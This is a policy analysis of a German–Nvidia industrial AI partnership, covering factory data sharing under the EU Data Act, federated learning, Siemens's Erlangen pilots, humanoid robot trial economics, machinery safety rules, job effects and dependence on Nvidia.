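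Manufacturers may still hesitate to use Chinese models, for legal or political reasons, and Europe offers fewer strong alternatives. Apertus is fully open but scores below Soofi S. The French company Mistral publishes weights but, according to *AI made in Germany*, doesn't disclose its training data. A model's national label is also less informative than it seems, because developers use work from other countries. Mistral is helping Nvidia develop Nemotron 4, according to 杨, and Cosmos 3 compresses video with an encoder from Wan2.2, an Alibaba model.

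Training from scratch gives a project full control over what the model learns, and SOOFI has shown that a German team can do it for language at moderate cost. Repeating this for every industrial task is harder to justify. In the expert statements collected in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), Patrick Glauner of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology recommends efficient models and concrete applications over ever larger language models. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich points out that leading language models take far more resources than models for other kinds of data.

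Ommer's group helped invent latent diffusion, a technique that removes noise from compressed images and that Cosmos also uses. Several of his former co-authors founded Black Forest Labs. Germany therefore has people who could build a video or robot model from scratch. Doing so may be most worthwhile for data that Nvidia and Alibaba lack, such as the pressure and vibration curves of thousands of machines. A model for this data could be small, and text from the internet would not be a substitute for the data.

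For the stopped press, the sensible course is to test Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a Qwen model and Soofi S on the same held-out stoppages and adapt whichever does best. Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027, so the engineers will soon have to choose again. With clean records and a good test, they could make that choice in a few weeks. A project without them would have to rely on Nvidia's own benchmarks.

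## Getting companies to share factory data

Merz asked the Mittelstand to let AI use its data, calling it a real advantage for Germany to use "all the data which is already available in our companies", as Stanciuc quotes him. The companies have a great deal of data, but little of it is ready for training a model, and many owners have good reasons not to share it.

### What a factory records

A hinge factory like the one with the stopped press typically has at least five kinds of data:

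- Sensor series are measurements over time, such as the oil pressure every millisecond.
- Machine programs set how far and how fast the press moves for each part.
- Drawings give the exact shape of the part and the tool.
- Maintenance records list alarms, repairs and replaced components.
- Video shows the machine, the workpieces and often the staff.

The sensor series are by far the largest data after video. A press with ten sensors, each taking 1,000 four-byte readings a second, produces 40 kilobytes a second. Forty such presses running 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, produce about 23 terabytes a year.

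Hardly any factory data reaches the public internet. People put articles and program code online for others to read, but the only outsiders interested in a company's pressure curves are its competitors. Many machine controllers also overwrite their readings after a few days, or store them in a format that only the manufacturer's software can open.

Companies that publish production data tend to first remove the information that shows what it means. For a public competition in 2016, Bosch released measurements from about 1.18 million parts, with more than 4,000 columns, but replaced the measurement names with codes. Contestants could try to predict which parts would fail inspection without knowing whether a column recorded torque or temperature. This protected Bosch's know-how but made the data nearly useless for a model meant to explain faults to a technician.

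### How much is ready to use

Bitkom has asked German companies how much they use the potential of the data available to them. In Bitkom's *Data Economy und Data Act* (2025), a representative survey of 605 companies with at least 20 employees, 60% answered "little" or "not at all". Bitkom (2026) surveyed 604 companies and got almost the same result, with 48% answering "rather little" and 13% "not at all". Only 5% said they used the potential fully, and 1% said they had no data.

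These answers support Merz's belief that a lot of data lies unused, but they don't show that the data is usable. A company may not use its data because the data is messy. The surveys also cover all industries and rely on managers' own judgement of their data's potential, which they may never have examined.

Other well-known figures have similar limits. When the European Commission proposed the Data Act in 2022, it said that 80% of industrial data is never used, but didn't explain in its announcement how anyone had measured this. McKinsey reported in 2015 that an oil rig with 30,000 sensors used only about 1% of its data. The German Economic Institute came closer to testing readiness in 2019, when it surveyed about 1,100 companies in industry and related services on how they manage data and classed more than four in five as beginners.

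Labels, the correct answers that go with measurements, are usually the scarcest ingredient for training. Good factories produce few faults to learn from. Only about 0.6% of the parts in Bosch's data had failed inspection. Suppose the hinge factory's 40 presses have 480 serious stoppages a year, and the repair notes give a confirmed cause for 150 of them. If engineers need data from the hour before each stoppage, the labelled examples cover 150 of the 160,000 hours the presses ran, or less than 0.1%.

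The size of a data collection is therefore a poor measure of its value. If the ministries later report how many terabytes companies have contributed but not how many records include a confirmed cause, the project may have collected mostly recordings of machines running normally.

### Why companies refuse

Bitkom (2025, English edition) reports that 500 of the 605 companies surveyed in 2025 provided no data to others, and names data protection and uncertainty as the main obstacles.

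Companies usually worry first about trade secrets. A force curve can show an expert which steel a supplier uses and how it shapes a difficult corner. Under the German Trade Secrets Act, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A company that uploads its machine settings without a confidentiality agreement could therefore lose legal protection for them as well as their secrecy.

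Companies often have no right to share the data they hold. A carmaker that orders hinges normally owns the drawings and binds the supplier to confidentiality. The supplier may also need to keep its own sensor data from the carmaker above all, because the carmaker's buyers could use strokes per minute and stoppages to work out what a hinge costs to make and demand a lower price.

Companies also worry that sharing data will help their competitors. An experienced supplier is better than a new one partly because it has twenty years of repair notes, and a shared model trained on them would give the new supplier some of that experience. Given Huang's advice to keep German knowledge at home, companies could also reasonably ask whether Nvidia's engineers will see their raw data. Rivals that exchange current figures on output or capacity also risk a cartel investigation. The Federal Cartel Office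 examined Catena-X, the car industry's data network, in 2022 and raised no serious objections, so companies can manage this risk with the right rules.

Finally, the works council, the elected body that represents a company's employees, can block a project until management reaches an agreement with it. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives it a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This clearly includes systems that record video or store repair notes with a technician's name and the time of each job. Councils may become more cautious if the EU loosens its data protection rules. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a study by the European Trade Union Institute found the planned changes would weaken employees' rights.

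### What the Data Act changes

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, often helps a manufacturer obtain its own data. SCL's *EU Data Act in force from 12 September 2025* explains that the Act lets users of connected products obtain the data those products generate and share it with others. Manufacturers must design products they put on the market after 12 September 2026 with this access in mind.

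If the press maker collects the pressure readings through its remote-maintenance service, the hinge factory can demand them free of charge and send them to a research institute. But it doesn't have to share them, so the Act gives the partnership no claim on factory data. The right covers only raw and lightly processed data from the machine, not drawings, repair notes or the press maker's own diagnoses. Machines from very small manufacturers are generally exempt.

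Article 4(13) also gives the hinge factory some bargaining power, because it lets the press maker use the machine's non-personal data only under a contract with the user. A press maker therefore needs its customers' consent to train its own AI on data from their presses, though it may already have obtained that consent in the small print of the purchase contract. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* recommends a separate provision on the data holder's own use of the data.

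The hardest dispute concerns trade secrets. Today the press maker can refuse access to protect them only in exceptional circumstances, and it must show that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the proposed amendment would drop the "exceptional circumstances" condition. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), the European Commission also wants to allow refusal when secrets are at high risk of reaching companies in, or controlled from, countries with weaker protection. A press maker might try to use this against a project with Nvidia, but it would have to argue that American law protects trade secrets less well than European law, which looks difficult.

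None of this is law yet. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 changed the AI Act, and the Data Act changes are in a separate part of the package. EU member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expected to settle its own in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, because Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported in December that a split in the largest party group had paused the Parliament's talks.

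Two days after Merz's appeal, Germany voted against the member states' position, partly because it found the protection of trade secrets too weak. His government was asking companies to share their data while seeking a stronger right for them to refuse. The two aims are compatible if companies share more willingly when they feel safe. But a stronger right to refuse mostly helps machine makers, who hold the data, and could hurt the many smaller factories that use their machines.

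Business groups want to go further. A paper from the Czech industry confederation SP ČR (2026) calls for excluding trade secrets from the Data Act, arguing that proving harm case by case is slow and uncertain. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that wider grounds for refusing to share data would concentrate control in the companies that already hold it. For the partnership, EDRi has the better argument, because a fault-finding model needs data from the presses' users, who can share only the readings they have access to.

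The pending package would also make one of the works council's concerns easier to handle legally. Under the member states' text, a repair record that uses a code instead of the technician's name would no longer count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the person. The works council would keep its rights under German law.

### Four ways to share

Companies can pool their data in one place, exchange it through a data space, train a model jointly without moving the data, or share synthetic data instead of real data.

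| Method | What leaves the factory | Main cost | Main leakage risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central pool | Copies of cleaned records | Cleaning and a trusted operator | One break-in exposes every member |
| Data space | Files for recipients with a contract | Software and common formats | A recipient breaks the contract |
| Federated learning | Changes to the model's weights | Computing and skilled staff at each site | Someone reconstructs records from the changes |
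| Synthetic data | Artificial records | Building and checking the generator | The generator repeats real records |

**Central pool.** A pool usually gives engineers the most to work with, because they can inspect the records and correct mistakes. In 2023, for example, research laboratories combined more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the combined recordings succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had developed themselves. But these were academic laboratories that wanted to publish, whereas hinge makers competing for the same order will need a neutral operator to run the pool. The European Commission plans "data labs" to do this, which would pool public and private data and replace personal details with codes.

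In a data space, each company keeps its files and lists them in a catalogue with conditions for their use. A customer requests a file through a connector, a program that checks both companies' identities and records the contract. The file then goes directly from one company to the other. Catena-X, which the federal government supported with more than €100 million, has offered this to the car industry since 2023. Companies use it mainly to trace parts and report carbon footprints. Manufacturing-X extends the idea to other industries with about €150 million in federal funding.

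A data space determines who may receive a file and for what purpose. It doesn't label the file's contents, and it can't physically stop a recipient from making a copy. Getting companies to use data spaces is also a problem. In 2025, 47% of companies told Bitkom that data spaces were still too complicated to use, up from 42% a year earlier, and 23% saw them as a threat to their business model.

Google researchers introduced **federated learning** in 2016. A coordinator sends the same model to every factory, and each factory trains it on its own records. The coordinator then averages the results and sends out the improved model for another round. Factories with more examples count for more in the average. Suppose three factories have 150, 50 and 100 labelled stoppages, and after a round of training one of the model's weights is 0.20 at the first, 0.50 at the second and 0.30 at the third. The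 new weight is (150 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.30) / 300, or about 0.28.

The records stay in the factory, but some information still gets out. In 2019 researchers at MIT reconstructed training images and text from the changes to a model alone. Secure aggregation can hide each factory's contribution. If one factory's change is 5 and another's is 7, they can agree on a secret number, say 100, which the first adds and the second subtracts. They send 105 and −93, and the coordinator learns only the sum, 12. Secure aggregation doesn't help if the finished model repeats a rare passage from the training data, so the partners would still have to test for that.

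The best evidence from competing companies comes from the drug industry. Ten pharmaceutical companies trained models together in MELLODDY, a European project that ended in 2022 and had a budget of €18.4 million. The joint models were about 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and could make confident predictions for about 10% more of the new types of molecule. These gains are modest for the price, but may be worth it in an industry where one failed drug costs far more.

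Smaller factories would probably find the method expensive. Ten factories that each bought a suitable €10,000 workstation would spend €100,000 in total, while a simple post-training run on rented chips would cost about €15,000. Nobody could compare records across factories either, so nobody would notice if one factory wrote "valve OK" after a repair and another wrote it after an inspection.

Engineers can make synthetic data by simulating a press, or by training a generator on real records and sharing only its output. Telekom's Munich data centre was meant to support this from the start, according to eeNews Europe's *Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA announce industrial AI cloud for Germany*. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI trained an object detector entirely on simulated images, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. That is accurate enough for a robot to pick up a toy block, but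 a press tool often needs precision of a tenth of a millimetre.

A simulator also produces only the faults its builders thought of, at the rates they chose. A generator trained on real data may reproduce that data. In 2023 researchers extracted near-identical copies of about 100 training pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Synthetic data work best as a supplement, for instance to show a known fault at many temperatures, with real stoppages kept for testing.

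### A supplier with 40 presses

Suppose the hinge factory belongs to a supplier that wants to build a fault-finding model with nine similar companies. The factory has 480 stoppages a year, lasting two hours each on average, and each hour of lost production costs €150, for a total of €144,000 a year. The supplier expects a model trained only on its own records to cut this cost by 8%, saving about €11,500, and a shared model to cut it by 20%, saving €28,800. Sharing would therefore save about €17,300 a year more than working alone.

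The supplier has to clean its repair notes whether or not it shares them. At half an hour per stoppage and €60 an hour, that costs €14,400. Sharing adds perhaps €15,000 for lawyers, an agreement with the works council and removing customers' details. The supplier would recover this added cost in about ten months. If the shared model cut the losses by only 12%, this would take more than two and a half years, so a small trial should come first.

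The supplier needs to share only the 150 stoppages with a confirmed cause, the hour of sensor readings before each one, and 150 hours of readings from normal running for comparison. That comes to about 43 gigabytes, or 0.2% of a year's readings. It should not share drawings, machine programs or video, and it should replace dates and part numbers with codes. The readings will still reveal the stroke rate, which the model may need, so carmakers must not get access to them.

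With so few examples from each company, a central pool at a research institute is a better choice than federated learning. Someone will have to read the notes and make them consistent. The European Commission's model contract terms, which Bird & Bird's *The EU Data Act* describes as non-binding, cover compensation and trade secrets and would give the lawyers a starting point. The supplier should insist on several conditions:

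- The institute may use the records only for fault diagnosis, and may not give raw data to carmakers, press makers or Nvidia.
- Nobody may use the records to judge individual technicians.
- Before each release, the institute plants invented customer names in the training data and checks whether the model repeats them.
- A company that leaves can have its records deleted and kept out of the next version. Removing them from a finished model is much harder, so the contract shouldn't promise it.
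- A company that leaves may keep using the version it helped to train.

It is harder to decide what companies should get in return for their data if the partners publish the model openly, as the government wants. Every hinge maker could then download it, including those that contributed nothing, so waiting would cost a company less than sharing. The partners could give contributors the model a year before everyone else. For this supplier, a year's head start is worth about €17,300, slightly more than the extra cost of sharing. Contributors also benefit because a model tends to work best on the kinds of press in its training data.

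The partners could also pay for data. *Datasharing-Anreize im Kontext des EU Data Act und Data Governance Act*, a study of incentives for sharing, works through one way to divide the gains, the Shapley value, which credits each company with what it adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. The calculation is shorter if the nine other companies are treated as one. If they would save €150,000 a year without the supplier, and all ten would save €200,000 together, the supplier adds €50,000 by joining last. If it joins first, it adds the €11,500 it could save alone, so its average is about €30,800. The supplier already saves €28,800 by using the model, so the others would owe it only about €2,000 a year.

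For that sum, the supplier would do better to negotiate for early access and the right to keep the model. If one of its carmaker customers still forbids sharing, the supplier can leave out records from the presses that make that customer's hinges and contribute the rest.

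## Putting the models to work in factories and smaller firms

A shared model benefits a factory only once the factory uses it every day, and German plants have published little evidence of daily use so far. The best-known figures, from Siemens in Erlangen, are projections. AI-controlled robots have worked on real production lines, but mostly in trials, and sometimes with error rates that would stop a line several times an hour.

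### Siemens's factory in Erlangen

Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen employs about 1,000 people and makes drives and frequency converters for other factories. As the summit opened, Siemens presented two applications there that it had developed with Nvidia in less than ten months. The companies are testing both during live production.

One application helps Siemens prepare camera inspections of circuit boards. The inspection software needs example pictures to find faults, and for a new design Siemens used to have to wait for prototypes to photograph. Cosmos now helps generate realistic pictures from the board's digital twin, a detailed computer model of the product. As Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen* reports, the generated pictures can also show faulty boards, which helps because real faults are rare.

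Siemens puts the savings at up to 85% of engineering effort and up to 40% of time to market, which are best-case figures rather than averages. It states the 85% as a fact in the bullet points at the top of its press release, but in the text below it says only that virtual preparation "can" achieve it. EconoTimes' *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%* (2026) rightly treats the figures as projections.

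The baseline is vague too. Siemens says preparing an inspection used to take several weeks, whereas Ostfriesen-Zeitung describes several hours of manual teaching at each change of board, with production stopped. Both may be true if a new board takes weeks and a variant only hours. But much of those weeks was waiting time, which used none of the engineers' hours. If engineers worked 40 hours on a board over six weeks, an 85% cut would save 34 hours. A company with 50 new boards a year would save 1,700 hours, and one with two would save 68, which might not cover the cost of building the digital twins.

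The other application helps plan production. When orders come in, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps) drafts several plans and shows their likely effects. The planners choose one and test it on a digital twin of the whole plant before using it. Siemens expects this to cut costs by up to 20%, but doesn't specify which costs. If a plant spent €100 million a year on production, including €1 million on planning, a 20% saving could mean €20 million or €200,000. The only baseline Siemens gives is that planners used to rely on their experience. It could measure the effect by using the agent every other week for six months and comparing overtime, stock and late deliveries.

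Siemens also says that productivity at its Erlangen plant rises by 7% a year. That is fast enough to double output per worker in about ten years, but Nvidia can't take much credit for it. The plant has been testing digital manufacturing for over a decade and already uses more than 100 AI algorithms. Siemens is investing €500 million in the wider Erlangen site and hasn't said how much of it will go to AI.

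Stanciuc reports that Siemens and Nvidia agreed to work together on AI-operated factories. Siemens describes the October announcement as a milestone in a partnership that the companies presented in January 2026, with Erlangen as the first site. In January, Siemens said that Foxconn, HD Hyundai, KION and PepsiCo were evaluating the tools. The October announcement added no price, duration or list of further factories. Erlangen receives about 3,000 customer visits a year, so it is a showroom as well as a test site. Before-and-after figures from a customer's plant would be much better evidence.

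### Agile Robots

Agile Robots, the Munich company in which Nvidia plans to take a stake, already has many fairly simple robots at work. Sacra's *Agile unbundles autonomous factory robots* counts more than 850 of the company's iw.hub transport robots at BMW plants. Agile Robots acquired the iw.hub business from BMW. The robots do useful work carrying material across busy factory floors, but this is little evidence of whether a foundation model can handle loose parts.

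The company's first humanoid robot, Agile ONE, is less proven. According to Heise's *Munich robotics company Agile Robots showcases its first humanoid robot*, it is 174 centimetres tall, weighs 69 kilograms and can carry up to 20 kilograms, and the company planned to start production in early 2026. Agile Robots lists loading machines, moving parts and using tools among its tasks, but these are still design goals. The company planned to train its own foundation model on real production data in Telekom's Munich cloud.

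Agile Robots' newest project with Nvidia is a version of its humanoid for researchers, called Agile ONE SN. The two companies presented it at Nvidia's Berlin conference, and it comes with a full set of software already installed, according to Gasgoo's *Agile Robots and NVIDIA Unveil Agile ONE SN Humanoid Robot for Research* (2026). TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026) reports that the company wants to build between 1,000 and 2,000 compact humanoids in 2027. Selling them all would not put 2,000 robots to work in factories, but it could help manufacturers later, because laboratories that use the same robot can more easily share recordings and programs.

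### Robot trials on real lines

Several companies have published figures from trials with humanoid or similar robots. All the results in the table come from the robots' makers or their partners.

| Site | Robot | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz lines, 2026 | Humanoid running Google DeepMind's models | Picking and packing car parts | 96% success |
| Siemens, Erlangen, published 2026 | HMND 01, from the British company Humanoid | Moving plastic boxes | 60 boxes an hour, over 90% success |
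| BMW, Spartanburg (US), 2025 | Figure 02, from the American company Figure | Loading sheet metal for welding | Over 90,000 sheets in about 1,250 hours |
| Factory in China, 2025 | A2-W, from the Chinese company AgiBot | Carrying boxes between stations | Over 800 boxes per shift |

The Mercedes-Benz result, which Google DeepMind published in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), is a proof of concept for the field, but it isn't evidence that Cosmos or any other Nvidia model can do the same.

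At BMW, Figure's robot averaged about 72 sheets an hour. Figure has said its target is to place more than 99% of sheets correctly. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) says AgiBot's robots completed two shifts during a three-hour livestream. If so, a "shift" lasted about an hour and a half, and a team of robots shared the 800 boxes.

A robot with a 96% success rate fails 40 times in 1,000 attempts. If a person needs two minutes to deal with each failure, those failures take 80 minutes of that person's time. Whether the robot is still profitable depends mostly on what happens during those two minutes.

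Suppose the robot and a person each take 30 seconds per attempt. A thousand attempts then take 500 minutes, a little more than a normal shift. The robot saves 500 minutes of packing but needs 80 minutes of help, so the company gains seven hours of labour, worth €280 at €40 an hour. Renting the robot for 580 minutes, including the interruptions, costs €145 at €15 an hour, which leaves the company €135 better off. Agility Robotics, an American maker, puts the cost of its own humanoid at $10 to $25 an hour.

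If each failure also stops a production line that earns €150 an hour, the 80 minutes cost another €200, and the company loses €65. The robot then breaks even at a success rate of about 97%, compared with about 89% without line stoppages. A rack that holds a few minutes' supply of parts between the robot and the line may therefore be worth more than a better model.

The calculation also assumes that the helper has other work nearby. With 40 failures in a shift, the robot needs help roughly every 13 minutes. If the helper has to stand by and wait, the savings disappear. One person could look after several robots, but five robots would need 400 minutes of help per shift, and some would fail at the same time. Unnoticed failures can be worse. A missing screw in a parts kit might take two minutes to fix at the packing table but an hour once the kit reaches the assembly line.

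Buyers should ask how many attempts a success rate comes from. If a robot succeeds in 96 of 100 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be from 90% to 98%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range narrows to about 95% to 97%, which is just enough to tell whether the robot is likely to reach the higher break-even point.

### From trial to routine use

If the hinge factory wanted a robot to pack finished hinges into boxes, it would have to take six steps, each with a typical way of going wrong.

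Packing is a good task for an AI-controlled robot because it is repetitive and a dropped hinge does little harm. Companies often choose a task because it impresses visitors. If the factory packed the same hinge all year, a chute and a counting scale would work better than any humanoid robot. An AI-controlled robot makes sense only if the factory packs many kinds of hinge and they arrive in varying positions.

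To set a baseline, the factory spends four weeks recording boxes per hour, wrong counts, scratched hinges and minutes of stoppage. Many companies skip this step and later compare the robot's performance with what people remember. Others start the project after a terrible month, when results would probably have improved anyway.

An engineer can use a computer model of the packing table to check in a few days whether the arm reaches every corner of the box and how long a cycle takes. The usual mistake is to make the simulation too tidy, so that hinges never stick together and the sun never shines into the camera. The factory should also test the vision software on a few hundred photographs of real hinges taken on an ordinary day.

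A factory can first run the robot alongside the old process, with people still packing while the robot fills a few boxes that someone checks. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) describes a similar start at a Chinese plant owned by Hprose, where a robot arrived in December 2025 for stress tests and adaptation before joining the line. AgiBot delivered another robot to the company in June 2026. Such trials often make the robot look more reliable than it is, because colleagues straighten a hinge here and there without writing it down. They also tend to drag on, so the factory should decide beforehand what result would end the trial. To be 95% confident that the robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, the factory needs to see about 300 successes in a row.

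Certification requires the supplier or the factory to show that the packing station is safe. Companies often leave this until last and then discover that the robot needs a fence or must move more slowly near people. If its cycle rises from 30 to 45 seconds, 1,000 hinges take 750 minutes instead of 500, and the factory needs either a second robot or a longer shift.

The robot needs regular maintenance because lenses get dirty, grippers wear out and customers order new hinges. Figure found that the forearm was the most frequent hardware problem on its robot at BMW. In a small company, the usual trouble is that the engineer who set up the robot leaves or the supplier's contract ends, and nobody notices the robot slowly getting worse. The factory should keep a box of 200 difficult hinges and run the robot on them every month and after every software update. It should also keep the previous version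 of the model in case the new one does worse.

### Safety rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Whoever combines a robot, a gripper and a conveyor into a working station must assess and document its risks and attach the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's statement that a product meets EU rules. A factory that builds a station for its own use takes on the manufacturer's duties. It can also take them on by changing an existing machine, or just the software, in a way that creates a new hazard. A small company is usually better off paying one supplier to take responsibility for the whole station.

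Stricter rules apply when machine learning performs a safety function. If a camera model detects whether someone's hand is in danger, and its behaviour can change as it learns, an independent body must examine it. The text is less clear about a model that stops learning before delivery. The factory can largely avoid the problem by using AI to select the hinge and a conventional light barrier to stop the arm whenever someone reaches in.

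Humanoids are harder to make safe than ordinary robot arms. An arm can lock its joints when the power goes off, but a two-legged robot may fall over, and Agile ONE weighs 69 kilograms. The international standards body ISO is still working on rules for robots that have to keep their balance. NVIDIA offers robot makers a safety platform and names Agile Robots among the companies using its tools. The platform may shorten the safety work, but the legal duties stay with the manufacturer.

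The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act delayed its high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain fields, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to exempt machinery from direct application of these duties and leave it to the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules. Those rules therefore matter more to the packing robot's builder than the August 2028 date.

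The December 2027 date could still affect the hinge factory through its planning software. An agent that assigns orders to presses is not high-risk under the employment rules, but one that assigns repairs to technicians based on how fast each has worked probably is. The factory would then have to tell employees and their representatives before using it, have a trained person supervise it and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

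### Reaching smaller firms

The government says it will next bring smaller companies into the work through Plattform Industrie 4.0, according to EconoTimes. Three industry associations founded the network in 2013, and the government joined its leadership two years later. The economy and research ministries share political responsibility for it, and the metalworkers' union IG Metall also takes part.

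The network is good at producing common standards and examples. Its members developed the Asset Administration Shell, a standard format for describing a machine and its data, which could save a small company from building a new connection for every machine. Members also founded Labs Network Industrie 4.0, which lets smaller firms try out technology in a laboratory before buying it. But working groups mostly reach companies that can spare an engineer for meetings, and a gearbox maker with 300 employees may have only one person who could attend.

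Germany has tried other ways of reaching smaller firms. From 2016 the economy ministry funded regional centres that gave them free advice on digital technology, and it later added AI trainers who visited companies. Visitor numbers and satisfaction surveys can show that people liked the help, but only a comparison with similar firms that got no help can show whether it changed production.

*Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (2019), by Comin, Licht and colleagues, found that companies' sales and productivity grew faster after they commissioned research from the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's largest organisation for applied research. The study tried to correct for ambitious companies being more likely to seek such help, but this is difficult to do completely. Because the companies paid for specific projects, the result supports hands-on work more than it supports seminars.

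A British experiment offers stronger but less encouraging evidence on small grants. In 2009 and 2010, the Creative Credits scheme in Manchester used a lottery to give small firms £4,000 vouchers for work with creative businesses. Six months after their projects, the firms that won vouchers were more innovative than those that did not, but after a year there was no clear difference. The benefit of a single voucher for computing time might fade in the same way if nobody helps the company afterwards.

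Germany could run a similar test quite cheaply. The economy ministry's Digital Jetzt programme, which subsidised small firms' digital investments until 2023, had so many applicants that it selected among them at random. If the partnership's first vouchers are also oversubscribed, the ministries could draw lots and, after two years, compare how many winners and losers use AI in production.

Personal help is expensive but affordable. If each adviser spends three weeks in a company and works 45 weeks a year, 67 advisers could help about 1,000 companies a year. At €120,000 each, they would cost about €8 million a year, a small part of the sum that *Handelsblatt* reported. It might be harder to recruit enough advisers who understand both presses and AI than to fund them.

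### Effects on jobs

Huang told his audience in Berlin that AI "can only augment your capability. It will not replace your capability," according to ABC News. 张 presents this as an answer to manufacturers' fears for jobs, but Huang was talking about German expertise, which the country can keep while employing fewer packers.

Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens's factory automation business, says factories are 30% to 40% automated today and thinks AI could raise that to 70% or 80%. He didn't explain what the percentages measure. If they refer to the share of tasks, a factory with the same output would need about 60% less manual work. Neike argues that only higher productivity can keep production in high-wage countries. He has a point, since a plant that moves abroad takes all its jobs with it, but the plants that stay may still employ fewer people.

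*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, found that robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs in Germany between 1994 and 2014, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Employers generally kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people. An earlier version of the study put the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot. The packing robot in the example would save seven hours of labour per shift, which is also nearly two jobs' worth if it works two shifts a day. However, the robots in the study mostly repeated fixed movements, and robots that can cope with disorder could replace people in many more tasks.

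German forecasts of how AI as a whole will affect jobs differ in tone. In a 2025 survey by the ifo Institute, 27% of companies expected AI to cut jobs in their industry or business within five years, as did 37% of manufacturers. The Institute for Employment Research, which belongs to the Federal Employment Agency, estimated with two partners the same year that AI would create or eliminate about 1.6 million jobs over 15 years but hardly change the total. The two results are compatible, because a hinge factory can cut jobs while a software company adds them. But a 55-year-old packer at the factory would have to change occupation, and perhaps move, to take one of the new jobs.

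IG Metall doesn't oppose AI in factories, but it wants works councils to have an early say and employers to pay for training. Unions also worry about the quality of the jobs that remain. In a 2016 survey by the German Trade Union Confederation, 46% of employees who worked with digital technology said it had increased their workload, and 9% said it had reduced it. The survey covered everything from e-mail to robots, so its results don't predict the effects of physical AI. But a worker who used to pack hinges and now has to intervene when a robot fails 40 times a shift might well report a heavier workload too.

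In companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote, management must negotiate with the works council before it introduces fundamentally new working methods that could seriously harm a large part of the workforce. The council can often also force management to accept a social plan, which may include severance pay. One packing robot would hardly count as such a change, so the two packers' prospects would depend mostly on whether the owner has other work for them.

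## Limiting dependence on Nvidia and the United States

Germany can gain control over its industrial AI by running open models in its own buildings, but it would still need American chips and software to train new versions. The government has named technological sovereignty as a goal, which, taken strictly, means being able to keep using, change or replace a key technology without anyone else's permission. The partnership could do much to help Germany keep using and change its AI, but has so far offered very little to help replace the technology it depends on.

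### The dispute over sovereignty

In June 2025 Merz called the planned data centre an "important step" toward digital sovereignty, Kobie reports in *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom team up for "sovereign" industrial AI cloud*. NVIDIA quotes Telekom's Tim Höttges making a similar argument, that Germany had "to build a stack here", meaning the hardware and software that AI runs on.

Their case is strongest when the alternative is renting a closed American model over the internet. The provider of such a model can change it, raise the price or switch it off, and the customer's data passes through the provider's servers. When an open model runs in Munich, a German company operates the machines and the factory can keep its own copy of the weights.

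However, some of Telekom's claims equate sovereignty with location. Schindera's example is the American company Perplexity, which would answer German users' questions from Munich. The processing would stay in Germany, but Perplexity could still end the service. Nvidia also describes the site as sovereign, although it relies on Nvidia's products. In that description, Hacker calls it a leap towards Germany's "own sovereign AI infrastructure" and lists Nvidia chips, networking and software.

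The day after the signing, Markus Beckedahl and Joris Leander Kanowski wrote in Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (2026) that sovereignty is "off the table". They say the German government has done nothing, or the opposite, since France and Germany put sovereignty at the top of their agenda in November 2025. In *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf* (2026), Beckedahl adds that Nvidia's investments entrench its power by drawing German start-ups into its ecosystem.

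Beckedahl also writes that Nvidia is getting €300 million for graphics cards. That sum is within the unconfirmed range reported by *Handelsblatt*, but in an article they wrote the same day, he and Kanowski say more cautiously that the purpose of the money isn't yet known.

The critics accept that little works without Nvidia at present, and they don't want Germany to stop buying its chips. They ask the government to also support alternatives and diversify supply chains. Two of the researchers in the statements by Glauner and colleagues welcome the partnership but hold much the same view. Patrick Glauner says it "must not be confused with technological sovereignty" and that hundreds of millions of euros won't be enough to build European suppliers. Björn Ommer calls it "a bridge, not a final stop", and thinks a country that shuts out the best available chips would lose the chance to develop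 its own AI.

The two sides mostly agree about the next few years but disagree about whether the government will develop alternatives to Nvidia's technology after that. For now, the evidence favors the critics, because the October announcements included no measure to develop a second source of chips or software.

### What would keep working

"Dependence on Nvidia" covers at least six layers, and a cut-off would affect each differently. The replacement times in the table are rough estimates for a project that adapts existing models.

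| Layer | Who controls it | After a cut-off | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Telekom owns them, Nvidia supplies them | They run, but repairs and expansion become difficult | One to two years for a site as large as Munich; similar speed on common tasks |
| CUDA software | Nvidia | Installed versions run without security fixes | Days for standard code, six months or more for specialised code; often slower at first |
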